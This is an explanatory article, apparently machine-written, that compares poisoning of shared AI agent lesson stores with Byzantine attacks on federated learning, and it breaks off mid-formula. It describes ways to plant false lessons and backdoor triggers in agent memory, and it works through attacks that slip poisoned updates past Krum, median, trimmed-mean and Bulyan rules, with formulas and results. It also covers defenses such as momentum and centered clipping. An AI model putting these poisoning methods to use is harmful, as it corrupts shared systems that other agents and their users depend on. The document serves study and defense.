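# Adaptive attacks in federated learning and the testing of filters for shared agent lessons

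## What is a lesson store, and why compare it with federated learning?

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system trained to produce text, to carry out tasks such as searching files, running code and filling in forms. By default, an agent starts each task with no memory of the one before, so many developers now give their agents a written memory. After a task, the agent writes a lesson, a short text meant to guide later tasks, and saves it in a lesson store, a memory that many agents write to and read from. This lets agents use each other's discoveries, but it also exposes them to each other's mistakes and to false lessons that an attacker has planted. A filter is any check that determines whether the system stores a lesson, retrieves it or acts on it.

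A similar problem arose earlier in federated learning, where many participants help train one shared model without handing over their data. The operator has to accept their contributions without being able to inspect the data behind them. Researchers proposed a series of rules for rejecting malicious contributions, and other researchers repeatedly defeated those rules with attacks designed to get past them. Designers of lesson stores now face much the same problem, except that the contributions are sentences instead of numbers.

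### From a finished task to a lesson

Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, describe a memory system that IBM has built into its own products. In one example, an assistant was filing an employee's expense claim for a café bill, and the receipt was a HEIC image. The assistant called the submission tool before converting the image and ended up calling it twice. The system then drew a guideline from the record of that task to convert receipts in unsupported formats first. When another employee's claim arrived with a TIFF receipt, the assistant retrieved the guideline, converted the file to PDF and submitted once. This took 10 steps, compared with 13 for the earlier claim, but the two claims differed, so the step counts do not measure how much the guideline helped.

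The system keeps the full record of the task, which researchers call a trajectory, and passes it to a language model with an instruction to extract lessons. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) includes one such instruction, which asks for one to three lessons with specific tool calls or strategies and rules out vague advice such as "communicate better". Jayaram and colleagues also ask for one to three lessons, and they mark each as evidence of success or failure based on the task's actual outcome, not the model's account of it. They could do this because their benchmark gives a pass or fail verdict for every task, which production logs rarely contain.

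Raw lessons repeat each other. If agents have trouble with the same interface in five tasks, they produce five versions of the same advice, and these crowd out other lessons at retrieval. IBM's system therefore groups near-duplicates and has a model merge each group into a single guideline, recording how many lessons it came from (its "support"). Using DeepSeek-V3.2, the system turned 147 trajectories into 290 lessons, then merged those into 191 guidelines.

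An agent with a new task can receive all the guidelines or a selection. The selection includes every guideline with a support of three or more, plus those whose source task most resembles the new task. The system measures resemblance with embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. It then puts the guidelines in the prompt, the text that the agent's model receives before it acts.

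In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe any such system as a store, a function that writes to it and a function that retrieves from it. A filter can check entries when they are written, when they are retrieved, or when the agent is about to use them, but often there is no filter. Dash and colleagues argue that agents treat retrieved entries as trusted knowledge, and that current systems have no robust way to track where an entry came from.

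### One store, many agents

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, keeps a shared memory for each code repository. In the design GitHub (2026) announced in January, the agent that reviews code can also use whatever the coding agent learns about a repository. Copilot checks each memory against the current code before using it and discards it after 28 days. The feature has been on by default for individual subscribers since March, according to GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026).

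*Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents ShareMem, a system that pools experience across different people. Each user has an agent with its own memory. When an agent accepts a change to its own lessons, a language model decides whether to add, revise or drop an entry in the shared pool too. For each task, an agent draws at most five entries in total from its own memory and the pool. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of recorded web-browsing tasks, agents with access to the pool got 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points more steps right than agents limited to their own users' lessons, depending on the language model.

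Pooling also appears to make bad material more harmful. When Hu and colleagues replaced the human demonstrations behind the lessons with records of agents' own, less reliable attempts, step success fell by 5.90 points for agents with the pool and by 1.53 points for agents without it. The comparison is imperfect because, as Hu and colleagues point out, the agents without the pool had no lessons from the website they were working on in that test, and so had less to lose.

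A lesson store can acquire a bad entry without an attacker. One IBM guideline with high support advised agents reading a list that an interface returns page by page to "loop until fewer than the page limit are returned." The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5. It received five items, took them for the last page, and stopped, so it failed a task that it had passed with no memory. Several independent lessons had converged on that guideline. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that support measures how often agents arrive at a lesson and does not guarantee that the lesson is right.

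*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes several ways to poison a shared memory. A malicious agent can write false information directly into it, an honest agent can read planted text on a web page and save it as its own knowledge, and an agent can behave well long enough to earn trust before it starts writing poisoned entries. In each case, the attacker has to succeed only once. Dash and colleagues contrast this with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent is reading. They point out that the hidden text must be present every time, whereas a stored entry can be retrieved again without further action by the attacker.

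If a fleet of 1,000 agents each run 20 tasks a day, and a bad lesson matches one task in twenty, agents will retrieve that lesson 1,000 times a day. An agent that follows it may then write new lessons based on the result, so deleting the original may not undo the damage. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) also lists ways contamination can spread outside the store, when agents copy poisoned content into shared files or pass it to outside tools.

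### One round of federated learning

Researchers led by Brendan McMahan named federated learning in 2016. Its best-known use is on phones. Google, for instance, has used it for its Gboard keyboard, to learn from what people type, which the company has good reason not to collect. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual procedure.

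A server holds the current model, which can be treated as a long list of numbers called parameters. In each round, the server picks a set of clients, typically 50 to 5,000 phones, to train the model. Each client downloads the model and trains it briefly on its own raw data, which never leaves the phone. It then sends the server the resulting changes to the parameters, called its update. The server combines the updates using a formula called the aggregation rule and applies the result to the model. Training usually takes 500 to 10,000 rounds.

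The simplest aggregation rule is the plain average. With n clients sending updates u₁ to uₙ, the server computes

new model = old model + (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

Averaging works well when every client is honest, but it gives no protection when one is not. For example, if nine honest clients each send an update of 1 for a parameter and one malicious client sends −99, the mean is (9 − 99)/10 = −9. The parameter goes down by 9, although the honest clients' updates would have raised it by 1.

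The attacker can also choose the value of the mean. With n clients, it produces a mean of T by sending n × T minus the sum of the honest values, which for T = −9 is −90 − 9 = −99. Adding honest clients does not prevent this. With 999 of them, the attacker sends −9,999 and the mean is again −9. The attacker does not need to know the honest sum exactly, because any error in its guess is divided by n in the mean. With ten clients, a guess that is off by 5 moves the mean by only 0.5. A real update has thousands or millions of parameters, and the same arithmetic applies to each one separately.

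### The correspondence

Some designers of pooled memory explicitly copy the design of federated learning. In *FederatedSkill* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), each agent turns its task records into a patch, a set of additions, edits and deletions to a library of written procedures. The agent sends only the patch to the server, where another agent merges the patches and sends each contributor a revised library. Yang and colleagues compare the patch to the model update in federated learning. *FedSkillGit* (2026) follows the same scheme, with agents exchanging small documented revisions much as programmers share code. The task records stay with the contributors, so the server has to judge each patch without seeing them, just as a federated learning server has to judge model updates without seeing its clients' data.

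| Role | Federated learning | Pooled lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Who contributes | Client | Contributing agent |
| What they contribute | Update | Lesson |
| What stands between a contribution and the shared result | Aggregation rule | Filter |
| What everyone then uses | Shared model | Lesson store |

Putting everyone's notes into a shared store unchanged is the text equivalent of careless averaging. *Federation over Text* (Yao, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) tested this, with no attacker involved, by pooling reasoning notes from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and giving them to agents running a stronger one, DeepSeek V4 Flash. On held-out office and research tasks, the stronger agents succeeded 84.7% of the time alone and 69.4% of the time with the pooled notes. Yao and colleagues think pooling probably passed on the weaker model's errors. When a server first compared the notes and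 merged them into more general insights, success rose to 87.4%.

The match between lesson stores and federated learning is imperfect. *Beyond Federated Learning* (Li, Funk and Saeed, 2026) proposes that hospitals' AI agents share records of clinical reasoning. It places these records at a different level of abstraction from model parameters, since they are text that a person can read and audit, and they can pass between models of different design.

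### The vocabulary of attack

Poisoning means contributing data, updates or lessons in order to make the shared result worse or to serve the attacker. There are three main kinds. General damage lowers overall quality, as would happen if the attacker sent a value like the −99 above for every parameter. Targeted damage affects only chosen cases, for example by teaching a mail classifier to let one company's spam through. A backdoor makes the system behave normally until a trigger chosen by the attacker appears, such as an odd phrase that causes the classifier to pass any message containing it. Lessons can do all three. A lesson recommending that agents skip their tests would do general damage, a false refund rule for a single airline would do targeted damage, and an instruction that applies only when a task mentions a certain project code would be a backdoor.

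A Byzantine client is one that may send anything, through fault or malice. The name comes from a puzzle about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger. A phone with corrupted memory and a careful saboteur both count as Byzantine, so a defense that claims to tolerate Byzantine clients has to withstand the saboteur as well as the faulty phone.

The saboteur is hard to find because honest contributions naturally vary, a variation called the honest spread. The ten-client example left it out by giving every honest client the same value, but real users type different things, so their updates differ. Lessons vary too. Of the 191 guidelines in the IBM experiment, 144 were each based on a single lesson. The full set raised task completion by 9.5 points, while a summary of twelve rules raised it by 2.9, and Jayaram and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare lessons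 that the summary dropped. A filter that treated rarity as a sign of poisoning would therefore do harm even with no attacker present. The false rejection rate, the share of honest contributions that a filter throws out, measures that harm. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended effect.

Neither rate means much without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources they have. Dash and colleagues give a clear one for agent memory. Their attacker wants to change an agent's later behavior and can plant text in web pages, documents, emails and tool outputs that the agent will read. The attacker cannot read or edit the memory, pose as the user or observe the agent's reasoning, and does not know which model the agent runs on. This threat model also excludes stores that several users share, so the results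 do not directly cover an attacker who has an account on a pooled store and can write to it like any other user.

An attacker's knowledge matters most when there is a defense to get around. In a fixed attack, the attacker, or a researcher playing the attacker, chooses the attack without regard to the defense under test. An adaptive attack is designed or optimized against that particular defense. The adaptive attacker may have read the defense's code, or may submit trial contributions and watch which ones get through.

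Suppose the server in the ten-client example adds a check that discards any value more than 10 away from the median (the middle of the sorted values), which is 1 here. An attacker who sends −99 as before achieves nothing, because the server drops that value and averages the other nine. But an attacker who knows about the check can send −9, which is exactly 10 away, so the server keeps it. The mean is then (9 − 9) / 10 = 0, and the honest clients' work for that round is lost. A researcher who tested the check only with −99 would have reported an attack success rate of zero.

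## How did poisoned updates get past rules built to reject outliers?

The server in the ten-client example dropped any value more than 10 away from the median, so an attacker who knew the cutoff could send a value exactly 10 away. The robust aggregation rules proposed in 2017 and 2018 have no fixed cutoff. The server compares the clients' updates with each other, and how far an update can differ from the others depends on how much the honest clients' updates vary. Attackers still got poisoned updates through, first by hiding one enormous change among a million ordinary values, and later by making a small change to every value.

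### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Suppose seven clients each send a value for one parameter. Six are honest and send 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1.0. The seventh is malicious and sends −99, which lowers the average of all seven values to −13.3. Let n be the number of clients (seven here) and f the largest number of malicious clients that the operator plans for (one here).

The simplest repair is the coordinate-wise median. For each parameter separately, the server takes the median of the clients' values:

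result[j] = median(u₁[j], u₂[j], …, uₙ[j])

In the example, the fourth of the seven sorted values is 1.0. The attacker gains nothing by sending −9,999 instead of −99, because only the order of the values matters.

The trimmed mean also handles each parameter separately. The server discards the f largest and the f smallest values and averages the remaining n − 2f. Here it drops −99 and 1.4, and the other five average 0.92.

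Krum, a rule from 2017, works on whole updates. It uses the ordinary straight-line distance, which for two updates u and v with d parameters is

‖u − v‖ = √((u[1] − v[1])² + … + (u[d] − v[d])²)

The server gives every client a score by adding up the squared distances to its nearest neighbors:

score(i) = sum of ‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates uⱼ nearest to uᵢ

It then applies the update with the lowest score and discards the others. In the example, each client's score covers four neighbors. The client that sent 1.1 scores 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.20, the lowest of the seven, so the result is 1.1. The malicious client scores about 40,000.

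### One enormous value in a million

Krum adds up differences across all parameters, so an update that differs a little in every parameter can get the same score as one that differs a lot in just one. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) used this weakness to design an attack in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*.

Suppose a model has 1,000,000 parameters, and honest updates vary around their mean with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a value from the average) of 1 on each parameter. The squared difference between two honest updates is then about 2 per parameter, or 2,000,000 in total, so the two are about 1,414 apart. Now suppose a malicious client sends the honest mean on every parameter except one, and adds 1,000 to that one. Its squared distance from any honest update is about 1,000,000 from ordinary variation plus 1,000,000 from the changed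 parameter. The malicious update is therefore also about 1,414 from each honest update, even though one of its values is off by 1,000 times the honest standard deviation. The largest change that can be hidden this way grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so larger models are more exposed.

An attacker that controls several clients can lower all of their scores by having them send the same update, because the distance between identical updates is zero. El Mhamdi and colleagues gave their attacker full knowledge of the honest updates in each round, but they point out that an attacker could also estimate the honest mean on its own.

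They tried the attack on two standard image sets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). On CIFAR-10, with 21 honest and 18 malicious clients, Krum's accuracy after 1,000 rounds was down by 33%. On MNIST, with 30 honest and 27 malicious clients, they stopped the attack after 50 rounds, and the model trained with Krum had not recovered 950 rounds later.

The median and the trimmed mean do not have this weakness, because they check every parameter separately. El Mhamdi and colleagues combined Krum with this per-parameter check in a rule called Bulyan. The server runs Krum, sets the winner aside, and repeats this on the remaining updates until it has selected n − 2f. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the n − 4f values closest to it. In the seven-client example, the server selects five clients and averages three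 values. If it takes the five updates with the best Krum scores instead of rerunning Krum after each pick, it keeps 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4. Their median is 1.1, and the three values closest to it also average 1.1.

They proved that, on average, each parameter of Bulyan's result stays within a small multiple of the spread among honest updates on that parameter. In their tests, with 30 honest and 9 malicious clients, a model trained with Bulyan was as accurate as one trained on the honest updates alone. With no attacker, training with Bulyan was slower than with plain averaging when each client based its update on only a few images, though the gap mostly closed at 24 images per update on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10.

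The rules differ in how many malicious clients they should withstand. The median and the trimmed mean need only an honest majority. With f malicious clients out of n, Krum needs n to be at least 2f + 3, and Bulyan needs it to be at least 4f + 3. For 51 clients, these requirements give the limits in the last column.

| Rule | Result in the seven-client example | Malicious clients it should withstand, out of 51 |
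|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −13.3 | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | 25 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.92 | 25 |
| Krum | 1.1 | 24 |
| Bulyan | 1.1 | 12 |

### The assumption behind the rules

All four robust rules treat distance from the other clients' updates as the sign of harm. They accept updates close to the rest on the assumption that these can do little damage. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) observed in *A Little Is Enough* that the designers of earlier attacks made the same assumption and tried to do harm with large changes.

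The assumption can fail without an attacker, because honest updates can also be outliers. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained a digit classifier on data in which half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to the next, and so on. They split the images among 16 honest clients, which each computed updates from one image at a time. Most updates in any round came from the two most common classes. With Krum or the median, the model learned those two classes and ignored the other eight, so its accuracy stopped at 75%, those classes' share of the data. The trimmed mean did not have this limit. The summary that dropped IBM's rare guidelines did similar harm.

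Baruch and colleagues challenged the assumption that poisoned updates are outliers by looking for updates that lie close to the honest ones and still do harm.

### Staying inside the honest spread

Baruch and colleagues study distributed training, in which an operator splits one dataset at random among many machines, so honest updates differ only by chance. They consider this harder for an attacker than federated learning, where clients hold different kinds of data and honest updates vary more. Their attacker controls m cooperating clients out of n, and does not need to see the other clients' data or know which rule the server uses.

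The attacker first has its own clients train honestly, then computes the mean μ[j] and standard deviation σ[j] of each parameter j across their m updates. Because the data are split at random, these are reasonable estimates for the honest clients too.

Next, it works out how far from the mean it can go. The reasoning is easiest to follow for the median. Suppose that all the malicious clients send the same value v, somewhat above the mean. If enough honest clients happen to send something even higher, v ends up in the middle of the sorted list, and the server takes it as the median. The number of honest clients that the attacker needs above v is

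s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − m

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The attacker does not control these s clients. It chooses v low enough that about s of them should land above it by chance. Assuming that the values follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), it looks for the largest z that satisfies

Φ(z) < (n − s) / n

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations above the mean. Finally, every malicious client sends μ[j] + z × σ[j] for every parameter.

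In an example from Baruch and colleagues, the attacker controls 24 of 50 clients. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs s = 26 − 24 = 2 honest clients with values above its own. Then (50 − 2)/50 = 0.96, for which a normal distribution table gives z = 1.75, so the malicious clients all send the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations.

This formula has a flaw. It treats 4% as the share of all 50 clients that need to land above v, but only the 26 honest clients can do so by chance. With z = 1.75, about one of them is expected to land above v, not two, and the chance of at least two is only about 28%. Counting honest clients alone, the condition becomes

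Φ(z) < (n − m − s) / (n − m)

For the same example, the right-hand side is 24/26 = 0.923, which gives a z of about 1.43. The expected number of honest clients above v is then two, as intended. A referee's report on the NeurIPS conference page for *A Little Is Enough* (2019) uses this second form of the condition, so the version submitted there probably had the corrected formula, while the earlier preprint has the first one. The difference matters little for the attack, because if too few honest clients land above v, the median falls on the highest honest values below v, which are still well above the mean.

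In the MNIST experiments, malicious clients shifted their values by 1.5 standard deviations, a larger z than either version of the formula allows. Baruch and colleagues made 12 of 51 clients malicious, the most that Bulyan should withstand. Here s = 26 − 12 = 14, so the preprint's formula gives (51 − 14)/51 = 0.73 and a z of about 0.6. The corrected formula gives a z of about 0.36. Baruch and colleagues justify 1.5 with the example in which the attacker holds 24 of 50 clients, about twice the share in their experiment. At 1.5 standard deviations, 12 clients cannot make their own value the median.

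Twelve high values push the median upward even if none of them becomes the median. The median of 51 values is the 26th from the bottom. With the malicious values near the top, that is the 26th of the 39 honest values, which in a normal distribution is about 0.4 standard deviations above the honest mean. Under plain averaging, 12 malicious values placed 1.5 standard deviations above the honest mean shift the result by 12 × 1.5 / 51, or about 0.35. So the median, which is meant to protect the server, moves slightly further than the average. The formula for z gives the range in which the attacker can set the median, but the attack can do harm well outside that range.

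### Why Krum picks the poisoned update

Krum fails for a different reason, which is that malicious updates can be as close to honest updates as honest updates are to each other. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, about 10 of the 51 clients were malicious, and they shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. With distances measured in standard deviations and parameters treated as independent, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2 per parameter, because each update contributes a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 1. The squared distance between a malicious update and an honest one is also about 2 per parameter, with 1 from the honest client's variation and 1 from the shift.

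Krum scores each client by adding up its distances to its 39 nearest neighbors (51 − 10 − 2), then picks the client with the lowest score. An honest client scores 39 × 2 = 78 per parameter. A malicious client has nine identical copies at distance zero, so it needs only 30 honest neighbors and scores 30 × 2 = 60. The server therefore picks a malicious update and applies it without averaging in any others.

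The calculation is only a rough guide. For the MNIST run, with 12 malicious clients and a shift of 1.5, it predicts that the server would choose an honest update, at 74 against 84.5. But Baruch and colleagues report that the server chose the malicious update there too. Real updates probably vary less evenly than the calculation assumes.

An attacker needs very few clients to defeat Krum, because the attack can succeed if Krum selects just one malicious update. When Baruch and colleagues varied the attacker's share of clients on CIFAR-10, 5% was enough to cut Krum's accuracy by 33%.

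### What the attack did to accuracy

On CIFAR-10, the model reached 59.6% accuracy with no attack. Accuracy fell under every rule when about a fifth of the clients were malicious and the shift was one standard deviation. Baruch and colleagues tested the version of the trimmed mean used inside Bulyan, which averages the n − 2m values nearest the median.

| Rule | Fall in accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy this implies |
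|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

The falls must be relative to the accuracy without an attack, because accuracy cannot drop by 66 percentage points from 59.6%. The third column follows from that reading, which another experiment in the paper supports. When every client was malicious, with the same shift and plain averaging, accuracy was 20.9%, almost exactly what the table implies for Krum. That would be expected if the server using Krum picked the malicious update in nearly every round, because the model would then learn as though no client were honest.

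Plain averaging came out best, although the other rules were supposed to improve on it. Averaging dilutes the attack, so when a fifth of the clients shift their values by one standard deviation, the average moves by a fifth of a standard deviation. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its first step, which uses Krum to select updates, increases the proportion of malicious ones. With 12 of 51 clients malicious, Krum selects 27 updates, and if all 12 malicious updates are among them, their share rises from 24% to 44%.

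Going back to averaging would not solve the problem, because a single client can set the average to any value. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker who does not know which rule the operator uses could assign one client to break averaging and use the rest against the robust rules.

The same order held on MNIST with 12 malicious clients and a shift of 1.5, though the damage was smaller. Baruch and colleagues attribute this to the easier task. Honest clients agree more closely about digits than about photographs, so a malicious update can't differ as much without standing out. When the researchers shifted every client's values by 1.5 standard deviations, accuracy on MNIST fell from 96.1% to 77.8%. On CIFAR-10 it fell to 17.5%, where guessing would give 10%.

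Both image sets are small, and one NeurIPS referee called the experiments oversimplified. The conference version of *A Little Is Enough* adds CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes, and its abstract reports a 50% loss of accuracy with less than 25% of clients colluding.

### Using the same room for a backdoor

An attack that ruins the model is easy for the operator to notice, even if the operator cannot tell which clients are behind it. So Baruch and colleagues also tried to leave the model working and add a backdoor. The malicious clients train on examples that carry the attacker's chosen answer, and they minimize

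loss = α × (error on the backdoor examples) + (1 − α) × (distance from the honest mean)

where they measure the distance on each parameter in units of z standard deviations. A larger α teaches the backdoor faster but pushes the update further from the honest ones. After training, they cut off any value that lies more than z standard deviations from the mean, so the update cannot leave the honest range on any parameter.

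In one version, the attacker wanted a single image to get the wrong label, and the models gave it that label more than 95% of the time. In the other, the attacker wanted the models to label any image with a bright 5 × 5 square in its upper left corner as class 0. The malicious clients, again 12 of 51, trained on 1,000 marked images per round, with z and α both set to 0.2. The table gives accuracy on normal images, then the share of marked images that the model labeled class 0.

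| Rule | Normal accuracy: MNIST | Normal accuracy: CIFAR-10 | Backdoor worked: MNIST | Backdoor worked: CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.1% | 59.6% | n/a | n/a |
| Plain average | 96.0% | 59.1% | 36.9% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3% | 55.6% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 95.2% | 52.5% | 100% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 95.3% | 51.9% | 99.9% | 84.3% |

On MNIST, the backdoor worked almost perfectly against all three robust rules and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. An operator who watched only normal accuracy would have little reason to suspect anything. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points. The drop might still escape notice, because an operator training a new model does not know in advance how accurate it should be.

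These results do not depend on the oversized shifts used in the earlier experiments. The backdoor succeeded at a z of 0.2, which is within the limit that both formulas give for 12 malicious clients out of 51. The attacker could have calculated that limit beforehand.

Plain averaging again resisted the attack best, but only because it was mild. In another MNIST run with z raised to 1 and α to 0.5, the backdoor worked every time under plain averaging, and the model kept 95.6% accuracy.

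### How small shifts add up

In a normal distribution, about one in six honest values lies more than one standard deviation above the mean, so a malicious update shifted by that much does not stand out in any single round. The attack does damage because the malicious clients push in the same direction every round, while honest errors go in all directions.

Suppose a server uses plain averaging on updates from 50 clients, 10 of them malicious. If each malicious client sends the honest mean plus one honest standard deviation for a parameter, the average shifts by 10 × 1 / 50 = 0.2 standard deviations in the attacker's direction. Random errors from the 40 honest clients partly cancel, but they still typically shift the average by √40 / 50, or about 0.13 standard deviations. After one round, the attacker's push and the honest noise are of similar size.

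Over 100 rounds, the pushes add up to 100 × 0.2 = 20. The sum of independent random errors grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the noise reaches about 10 × 0.13 = 1.3. The attacker's contribution is then about 15 times the noise, although none of its clients sent an unusual value.

This leaves out the honest clients' updates, which start to pull the parameter back as it drifts from a good value and the model makes more errors. Suppose this pull is 1% of the distance drifted in each round. The malicious clients' updates include it too, because they start from the honest mean. The drift then reaches about 13 after 100 rounds, compared with 20 without the pull, and eventually levels off at 20, where the pull of 0.2 per round cancels the attackers' push of 0.2. Honest training limits the damage but does not undo it while the attack continues. If the pull is weaker, the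 drift goes further before it stops.

The numbers are only an illustration, since real models have many parameters that affect each other, but the mechanism matches what others have found. Karimireddy and colleagues ran the attack against the median, trimmed mean, Krum and two other rules on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell significantly under all five.

### Did the attack just break the defenses' assumptions?

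One referee on NeurIPS's page, who was explicitly playing devil's advocate, summed up the message as "outside their working hypothesis, mainstream defense mechanisms do not work" and asked whether this was a tautology. The proofs behind the robust rules hold when honest updates vary little enough, and the attack needs them to vary more, so its success does not contradict the proofs.

The referee is right about the proofs that these rules make a model converge (settle on a good solution as training goes on). But the proofs assume conditions that often do not hold in practice. The conference version of *A Little Is Enough* reports that honest updates vary enough for the attack to work even on MNIST, one of the easiest tasks in the field. Karimireddy and colleagues add that the existing guarantees generally depend on each client using an extremely large batch of data for each update, or on other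 unrealistic assumptions.

The objection also does not cover everything the defenses' designers proved. Bulyan guarantees that each parameter of the result stays within a small multiple of the spread of the honest updates. An attack that moves each parameter by one standard deviation respects that limit, but the model still fails because a bound on each parameter in one round does not rule out a small error on every parameter in every round.

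Another referee objected that Baruch and colleagues were wrong to say that all existing defenses shared the assumption. Draco, a defense from 2018, has clients do redundant work so that the server can correct wrong answers whatever the attacker sends. But Karimireddy and colleagues explain that these schemes suit settings such as a data center, where the operator fully controls the machines. They do not work in federated learning, where clients keep their data to themselves and the server cannot give two of them the same task.

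The third referee asked whether the 12 malicious clients in the experiments used only their own data, which the paper did not make clear. If they used the honest clients' updates, the experiments would not support the claim that an attacker does not need those updates. The referee also wondered whether anyone currently trains models on machines they do not trust.

### Why a rule without memory cannot win

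The devil's advocate left open whether a better rule could drop the assumption. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can if the server uses only the current round's updates and ignores who sent what in the past. Their proof compares two situations that would give such a server identical updates.

Suppose there are 600 clients, and up to 60 of them may be malicious. In the first situation, all 600 are honest, but the data contain a few rare examples. In each round, every client has a 1 in 60 chance of drawing one, and those that do send a value far from the others. About ten clients do so in a typical round, a different ten each time. The model should learn from these values because they are informative.

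In the second situation, there are no rare examples, and all honest clients send the same value. But in each round, ten malicious clients send the far-off value, the same number of clients that sent it in the first situation. The server therefore receives the same list of values in both situations. If it keeps the ten far-off values, it is wrong in the second situation, and if it discards them, it is wrong in the first. More rounds don't help, because the lists are the same in every round.

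Whatever the rule, the error that remains in at least one of the two situations is at least a constant times

δ × σ² / μ

Here δ is the largest share of clients that may be malicious, and σ² is the variance of honest updates. The symbol μ, which is not the mean from the attack above, measures how strongly the honest updates pull the model back toward its best value. The error grows with δ and σ², and it becomes very large when μ is small, as in the drift calculation. This result applies to the median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan.

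In the first situation, the far-off values come from different clients each round, while in the second they keep coming from the same group of at most 60, so a server with records of past rounds can tell the two apart.

### Giving the server a memory

Karimireddy and colleagues add this memory through momentum, a running average that developers commonly use to speed up training. Each client keeps its own average and sends that in place of its latest update. If gᵢ is what client i computes in the current round, it sends

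mᵢ = (1 − β) × gᵢ + β × (the mᵢ it sent last time)

With β = 0.9, this is roughly an average over the last ten rounds. An honest client's random errors partly cancel in the average, which cuts their variance to a tenth or less and their standard deviation from 1 to about 0.3 at most. A malicious client that pushes by 1 in every round still averages 1, because its pushes don't cancel. Its average is now more than three standard deviations from the honest mean, where a robust rule can reject it.

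The attacker can stay within one standard deviation of the honest mean by cutting its shift to 0.3 or below, but the drift per round then shrinks in proportion. With β = 0.99, the honest spread falls to 0.1 at most, and the attacker has to reduce its shift again. Momentum narrows the range in which an attacker can hide and so limits the harm it can do there, but it does not identify the attacker.

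Momentum changes what the clients send, so the server still needs a rule for combining it. Karimireddy and colleagues proposed one called centered clipping. The server starts from v, the result of the previous round, and computes

new v = v + (1/n) × sum of (mᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖mᵢ − v‖)

If a client's contribution is within a distance τ of v, it counts in full. If it is further away, the server moves it straight toward v until the distance is τ. A single client can therefore move the result by at most τ/n. The server never discards a contribution, so unusual honest clients still have some influence. In the test with unequal classes, centered clipping did not stop at 75% as Krum and the median did.

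To test the combination, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients under four attacks, including the one by Baruch and colleagues. The attacker controlled 11 clients for inner-product manipulation, which also hides small changes within the spread of honest updates, and 5 for each of the other attacks. Momentum generally improved every rule, most clearly against the attacks that rely on small repeated shifts. With centered clipping, accuracy under these attacks came very close to that of training with no attacker. Their proof for centered clipping covers only up to 10% malicious clients, while the experiments had 20% or 44%.

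### Where the memory fails

The proof assumes that all clients draw on the same kind of data. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that defenses built on this assumption can fail in federated learning, where one phone's owner types in Finnish and another's in Tamil. Averaging a client's updates over time cancels its random errors but not its lasting differences from other clients, and an attacker can hide among those differences. They also treat backdoors as a separate, open problem. Their experiments measure only the model's accuracy, and the backdoor experiments on MNIST showed that a model can stay accurate while containing a backdoor.

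Momentum also needs clients to take part regularly, but in most federated learning systems the server picks only some of them in each round. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026), in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, point out that most of the picked clients may be malicious even when most clients overall are honest. For example, if 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 10 at random, at least six of the ten will be malicious in about 0.4% of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, there is about a 98% chance that this happens at least once. No rule that uses only the picked clients' contributions can protect the model in such a round.

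Otsuka and colleagues have the server store the last momentum each client sent. In every round, the server combines the new contributions with the stored ones, giving older ones less weight, so that malicious contributions remain a minority. In their tests on CIFAR-10, with 20% of clients malicious and 10% taking part in each round, this gave the best accuracy of the methods they compared, some of which failed completely.

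All of this works only if the server can recognize a returning client. Karimireddy and colleagues show that if the attacker can control a different set of clients in every round, no method can guarantee that training reaches the right answer, even one that uses memory. The same problem arises if one attacker can pose as many clients, or return under a new name after building up a bad record. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that operators register all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification.

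## What happened when attackers optimized against a specific rule?

Baruch and colleagues used the same attack formula against every rule. Other researchers tailored their attacks to a specific rule, such as Krum or the trimmed mean. In every round, their programs calculated the update that would do the most harm and still get past that rule. When defenders repaired the rules, the same method usually produced an attack on the repaired versions too.

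### Pushing the model backwards

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turned the attack into an optimization problem that the attacker solves afresh in each round. For each parameter j, let s[j] be +1 if the parameter would go up in this round without an attack, and −1 if it would go down. Let w be the model that the server would produce without the attack, and w′ the model that it produces with the attack. The attacker chooses its clients' contributions to maximize

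s[1] × (w[1] − w′[1]) + … + s[d] × (w[d] − w′[d])

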